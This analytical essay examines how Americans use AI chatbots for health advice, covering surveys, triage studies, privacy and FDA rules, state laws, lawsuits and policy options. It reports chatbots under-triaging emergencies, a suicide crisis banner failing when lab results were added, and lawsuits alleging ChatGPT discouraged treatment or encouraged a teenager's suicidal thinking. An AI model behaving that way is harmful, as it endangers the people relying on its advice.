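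KFF found that 58 per cent of people who had asked AI about physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, but only 42 per cent of those who had asked about mental health later saw a professional. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese's report on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, found that 14 per cent of recent users said AI advice had led them to skip a healthcare visit in the past 30 days.

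Gallup projects this to 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. West Health (2026), Gallup's partner, estimated that about 66 million Americans had ever used AI for health advice, and 14 per cent of 66 million is roughly nine million. The two figures may rest on differently worded questions. The survey also does not show how many of the skipped visits were for minor illnesses such as colds, where staying at home saves time and money, and how many were for conditions such as a blood clot in the lung, where it could be fatal.

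Speed is the most common reason for asking a chatbot. In KFF's poll, 65 per cent of users called quick information a major reason, 36 per cent felt more comfortable looking things up privately, and 19 per cent couldn't afford to see a provider. Among users under 30, 38 per cent had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. In Pew's survey, 48 per cent of upper-income adults used health chatbots, compared with 28 per cent of lower-income adults. But poorer users more often turn to AI because they can't pay for a doctor's visit. Raynes and Maese report that 32 per cent of recent users in households earning under $24,000 had done so for this reason, compared with 2 per cent in households earning $180,000 or more.

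### What the products connect to and disclaim

On 23 July 2026, OpenAI opened its health product to adult ChatGPT users in the United States, including those on the free plan, and renamed it Health in ChatGPT. Users can connect it to Apple Health, the clinic chain One Medical, the testing company Function Health and records from many hospitals. These include records held in Epic and Oracle Health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

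In the January version, users had to enter a separate space to get the full benefit. OpenAI found that more than 70 per cent of health conversations among people with access took place outside it, so ChatGPT can now draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. It can also give an update unprompted when a new record arrives or when it detects a trend in Apple Health data, according to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*. If the woman with diabetes connected her records, ChatGPT might mention a rise in her blood sugar while she was planning dinner. This is convenient, but it makes it harder for a regulator to distinguish the health product from the general chatbot.

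OpenAI has kept its disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment and tells users with urgent symptoms to seek professional help, but it also advertises how well its models recognise when someone may need urgent care. Advising people how soon to see a doctor is triage, which clinics normally assign to a trained nurse.

Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also introduced consumer health features in early 2026. Amazon's assistant differs most from ChatGPT because it can pass a patient to a clinician at One Medical, the clinic chain Amazon owns.

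### When lay people use the chatbot

The best-known trial of chatbots with lay users found that people using the chatbots did much worse than the chatbots did alone. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford published it in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios from a set of ten, such as a young man with a sudden, severe headache. Each participant had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine.

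| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using those chatbots | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming a relevant condition. Users often left out important details. The chatbots usually mentioned a relevant condition, but mixed it with wrong suggestions, and many users picked a wrong one. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in slightly different words, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was told to get emergency care.

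Companies have since replaced all three models, and newer ones may generate better questions. But more medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the older models could already name the condition about 95 per cent of the time. The trial is also limited because its participants were acting out somebody else's illness. A person with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or be too frightened to describe it well.

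Bean's result affects how to interpret every test in which researchers type a complete, orderly case into a chatbot, because such tests measure the chatbot's knowledge and judgement but leave out the patient.

### Triage tests of newer models

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the product within weeks of its launch. They wrote 60 cases and collected 960 responses by varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52 per cent), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours rather than going to the emergency department.

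The figure got a lot of attention, but all 64 responses came from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes called ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health correctly identified a slightly raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing, but then gave too much weight to the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. It missed none of the emergencies in a further 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. The test shows that ChatGPT Health handled one kind of asthma attack badly, but it does not measure how often the tool misses emergencies in general.

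The test's format also affected the results. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 cases to six general models, though not to ChatGPT Health. On the basic versions of the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17 per cent of the time with the original multiple-choice format and 50 per cent when they could answer freely. In all of the free-text "failures", the models recommended care the same day, which the scoring counted as too slow. Many of the free-text answers also depended on something the patient was asked to check or report, such as a reading from a home device. In a real conversation the patient could reply with that information, though Bean's trial suggests that many wouldn't.

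Ramaswamy and colleagues' findings on suicide are more troubling and depend less on the answer format. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a crisis line when a user seems to be at risk. For a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. It appeared in none when the researchers added normal blood test results to the same message, although such results have no bearing on whether someone needs a crisis line. Across 14 versions of such cases, the banner appeared for only four.

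*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 test of later models on 150 questions about breathing and the lungs. Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than was needed for four of the 50 questions that called for emergency care.

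| Test | Model | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | ChatGPT Health, early 2026 | 52% (two scenarios) |
| Fraile Navarro and colleagues | Six general models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% to 50%, depending on format |
| Xiao and colleagues | ChatGPT-5.5 | 8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Grok 4.1 | 22% |

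The tests in the table used different cases and scoring, so the rows don't show a trend, and the companies have since released newer models. In an earlier test, *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged between 5 and 13 per cent of answers unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The chatbots in that test included older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

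A chatbot may also give better advice than an official symptom checker. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini advised going to hospital in all five emergency cases. The online symptom checker of England's NHS 111 service suggested a call with a nurse for one of them, an eye condition that can cause blindness within hours. Both chatbots were too cautious about a kidney infection. Five emergencies are too few to rank the services, but a symptom checker is a better comparison than a specialist, because it is the alternative a patient has at home at midnight.

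### Benefits, and harm outside the laboratory

Chatbots seem to help most when the patient is still going to see a doctor. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google chatbot that asks about the patient's condition, explains what to expect at an appointment and draws up questions to ask, in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. The control group used a plain chatbot built on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among users who answered a survey, 74 per cent of those with the visit-preparation chatbot felt prepared for their visit, against 57 per cent of those with the plain one. Clinicians who read a sample of conversations rated the two chatbots as similarly safe.

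This supports Bean's finding, because software that leads the conversation can get more information from a patient than software that waits for the patient to volunteer it. However, the study had no group without a chatbot, and all its authors worked for Google. It randomised 5,960 people, but only 802 of them held a conversation that counted. Surveys also give some support. In Gallup's, 46 per cent of people who had used AI for health information said it made them more confident when talking to a provider.

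The strongest evidence that chatbots can help patients without a doctor comes from mental health. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published a trial in *NEJM AI* of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot they had built for therapy. They gave it to 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder for four weeks and put 104 others on a waiting list. Among users with depression, depressive symptoms fell by about half on average, far more than on the waiting list. But staff monitored the conversations and could step in, a safeguard that people confiding in an ordinary chatbot don't have. Almost any kind of attention may also improve symptoms more than being on a waiting list does.

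Serious harm happens, although nobody knows how often. A 2025 case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases* describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, developed paranoia and hallucinations, and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't tell whether he had asked about food or about something else, such as cleaning. In the Gallup survey, 11 per cent of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe, a figure that excludes unsafe advice they did not recognise as unsafe.

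### Rules that apply without a clinician

The federal exemption for clinical decision support doesn't cover software for patients, but that doesn't mean the FDA regulates every health chatbot. The agency must first show that the software is a device, meaning its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. It judges intent partly by the maker's claims. Congress has separately excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, and the FDA leaves most low-risk fitness and sleep products alone under the wellness policy it revised in January 2026.

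Advice on getting more sleep is clearly outside medical device law, and a product sold to detect blood clots is clearly inside it. Most health conversations fall between the two. A general-purpose chatbot can discuss both sleep and blood clots in a single conversation, while its maker states that it does not diagnose. If the FDA accepts that disclaimer, a small company that honestly advertises a diagnostic chatbot faces much heavier regulation than a large company whose chatbot does the same thing for millions of people but is advertised more modestly. Woebot, a therapy chatbot app that used scripted replies and had been through clinical trials, shut down in June 2025, and its founder blamed the difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

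The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against false or unsupported claims about any product, whether or not it counts as a medical device. It alleged that DoNotPay, which had sold its chatbot as a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether the chatbot performed like a human lawyer. In early 2025 it finalised an order requiring the company to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. The same reasoning would apply to a "robot doctor", but it would be little use against a company that says its chatbot is not a doctor and lets users find out what it can do.

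Privacy law has a similar gap. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers doctors, hospitals, insurers and their contractors. When the woman with diabetes sends her hospital record to ChatGPT, HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but not ChatGPT's. OpenAI offers no business associate agreement for the consumer product, but it promises not to use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its foundation models or target advertising. Conversations that don't use connected data follow the user's ordinary settings. A patient who only types in her symptoms may therefore get less protection than one who connects her whole record, though she would probably expect more.

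The FTC can hold a company to its privacy promises. In 2023 it acted against GoodRx, a drug discount service, and BetterHelp, an online therapy company, for sharing users' health information with advertisers after promising not to. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. A separate FTC rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about data breaches. Washington State goes further than the FTC and most other states. Its law generally requires consent before a company collects health data it doesn't need for the service, and allows residents to sue over violations.

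States have been most active in regulating chatbots that imitate professionals. California's ban on implying that advice comes from a licensed clinician covers both physical and mental health. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts their use of data and advertising. California and New York also require operators of companion chatbots, which people use for company and emotional support, to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

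These laws don't cover most of what people ask chatbots about their health. The Illinois therapy act, for example, bars an AI company from selling therapy by chatbot, but people in the state can still ask the company's general chatbot whether to stop taking an antidepressant.

### Cases against developers

Lawsuits may fill some of the gaps in physician-centred rules. Scott Winters, a former pastor, has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from seeking treatment before he had a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should not replace medical care, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Brings Medical Records Into ChatGPT*, which cites CBS News.

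Winters would probably have to prove that he would otherwise have gone to hospital in time. But he has two advantages over a patient whose doctor relied on AI. There may be a written record of what he asked and what ChatGPT answered. And because he used ChatGPT without a doctor, OpenAI can't argue that it only had to warn the doctor, as makers of medical products usually can. OpenAI can point to its disclaimers, and a court would then have to decide how much weight to give a general warning when the specific advice was to stay at home.

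The suits over suicide raise a harder question about what a chatbot should do once it recognises danger. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. If that is right, repeated referrals did not prevent his death. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

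Public authorities have so far mostly investigated chatbot companies. In August 2025 Texas's attorney general opened an investigation into whether Meta and Character.AI were deceptively marketing chatbots as mental health tools. The next month the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, particularly for children. No American regulator appears to have penalised a company solely because its general chatbot gave a patient wrong medical advice.

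### What the AMA asks of Congress

In April 2026 the AMA wrote to members of Congress about chatbots, mainly those that people use for mental health support. According to its announcement of the letter, the AMA wants chatbots to disclose clearly that they are AI and wants Congress to stop them presenting themselves as licensed clinicians. Companies would also have to monitor a chatbot's safety continuously, make sure it can detect suicidal thoughts and explain what human oversight it has, if any, according to Healthcare Dive.

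Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the AMA also asked for legal limits on chatbots that diagnose or treat mental illness, with FDA review when their output works as clinical care and FTC enforcement against deception. In *AI chatbots and mental health*, the AMA asks Congress to ban advertising aimed at children, require clear labels on other advertising, and stop companies from sharing users' information with outside advertising and tracking firms.

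These requests are sensible, and none of them puts a physician in charge. The AMA treats the consumer chatbot as a product that the government should regulate, and it has little practical alternative, because the woman's own doctor can't direct a tool she hasn't told him about. The physicians who help OpenAI write its tests influence the answers that millions of people receive, but they don't treat any of those people and have no duty to her as a patient. She directs the chatbot herself, and neither the AMA nor a medical board has any authority over her.

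A doctor could direct a patient's use of a chatbot by recommending it for a specific purpose, such as recording symptoms between visits, and agreeing with the patient on when to call. The doctor would then have chosen the tool and set limits on its use, but most patients who use chatbots started on their own.

The letter's focus on mental health also leaves out much of what patients ask chatbots about. Limits on AI diagnosis of depression wouldn't help someone whose chatbot mistakes a blood clot for a strained muscle, and Pew's figures suggest that people ask most about physical symptoms and test results.

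### The case for patients deciding for themselves

The argument for leaving patients free to use chatbots starts with their right to make decisions about their own bodies. An adult may refuse surgery against every doctor's advice, so it would be odd if she needed a professional's permission to read about it. Doctors have also been wrong before about how much patients should know. In a survey published in *JAMA* in 1961, 90 per cent of responding physicians preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. By 1979, 97 per cent preferred to tell them. Federal rules now generally require hospitals to release test results to patients without delay, often before a doctor has explained them. In KFF's poll, 28 per cent of AI health users called this a major reason for turning to a chatbot. A health system that gives patients abnormal results without explanation has little ground to object when they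 ask a chatbot what the results mean.

Poor access to care strengthens the case for letting patients use chatbots without a clinician. OpenAI's vice-president for health products, Ashley Alexander, told reporters that "not everyone has access to quality care or care in a timely manner", according to Fierce Healthcare. She has a product to promote, but she is right. A chatbot is available at any hour, costs little or nothing, and will explain a diagnosis repeatedly. It may also reach people who have stopped relying on doctors, since 21 per cent of recent users in the Gallup survey had turned to AI partly because a provider had dismissed or ignored them. For many of these people, the realistic alternative is a search engine, a relative or nothing. A chatbot that is sometimes wrong could easily be better than all three, and a rule that held it to the standard of a careful doctor would take away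 help without providing a doctor.

The stronger objection to health chatbots that patients use without a clinician is that a patient who gets bad advice may have no remedy, whereas a doctor who gives bad advice can lose a licence and usually carries insurance. Critics usually object instead that patients can't judge the advice, but that is partly true of doctors' advice too, and patients are still allowed to act on it. People with no doctor have the strongest claim to keep the chatbot, but they also have the most to lose if it is bad, because they are the least likely to have anyone catch a mistake. This is a reason to make chatbots better more than to have fewer of them.

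The US has a precedent for this. In 2013 the FDA told 23andMe, a consumer genetics company, to stop selling health reports that the agency hadn't reviewed, and doctors worried that customers would misread them. The FDA later let the company sell some reports directly to the public, after 23andMe had shown, among other things, that ordinary people understood them. A similar test for health chatbots would, like Bean's, measure whether people using them make good decisions.

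### Four ways to respond

| Response | Example | What it can prevent | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Illinois's ban on AI therapy | Companies selling untested treatment | Users move to general chatbots, or go without |
| Disclosure | California's ban on implying a licence | Mistaking a chatbot for a clinician | Doesn't correct a wrong answer |
| Referral | Crisis banners, advice to go to hospital | Delay in an emergency that the chatbot recognises | Needs care that the patient can reach and afford |
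| Clinicians behind the chatbot | Amazon's link to One Medical, Doctronic's video visits | Leaving a patient with advice that nobody can act on or answer for | Price, staff, and the unsupervised conversation beforehand |

Restrictions are easiest to defend when a company sells its chatbot as treatment or aims it at children. Pew Research Center found that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress. But banning therapy chatbots can lead people in distress to use chatbots that weren't designed to help with it instead. If larger trials confirm Therabot's results, a complete ban would be hard to justify in places with long waits for a therapist.

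Disclosure is easy, and companies have little excuse for letting a chatbot claim a medical degree. Sonali Sharma and colleagues found that the share of models' answers to health questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26 per cent in 2022 to about 1 per cent in 2025. Bringing disclaimers back might not change much, because people already suspect that the chatbot may be wrong and sometimes skip the doctor anyway. Only 4 per cent of recent users in the Gallup survey strongly trusted AI health information, and Healthcare Dive reports a Pew survey from late 2025 in which just 18 per cent rated chatbots as highly accurate. A warning about a specific danger, such as "this could be a clot, and I can't rule it out", would be more useful than a general one under every answer.

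Referral keeps the chatbot open to everyone and reserves clinicians for the people who need them, but it works only as well as the chatbot's triage. Making a chatbot more cautious would catch more emergencies, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health already over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses to problems that patients could have watched at home. Most of these 83 responses suggested an appointment, and none recommended the emergency department. If 1,000 people with minor complaints got advice at that rate, about 650 would be looking for appointments they didn't need, in competition with patients who did need them. Referral also does little for people who use the chatbot because they can't afford a visit.

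A service with its own clinicians deals with that problem better, at least for people who can pay. Doctronic's video visits cost less than most uninsured patients would pay at a clinic. Once a clinician takes over, they can prescribe, order a test or notice that the patient looks ill. The ordinary rules on licensing, malpractice and privacy apply to that clinician too, so there is now a physician whom the AMA's condition could bind. Whether a conversation reaches a clinician still depends on the chatbot or the patient, and a company that earns money from visits has a reason to recommend them.

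Staffing limits how many users could get a clinician's time. If one in 100 of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users needed ten minutes with a clinician, the service would take about 12,500 clinicians working 40 hours a week, a large but imaginable workforce. Ten minutes for every user would take 1.25 million clinicians, more than all the practising physicians in the United States. Even the most generous service of this kind would therefore leave nearly all conversations to the chatbot alone.
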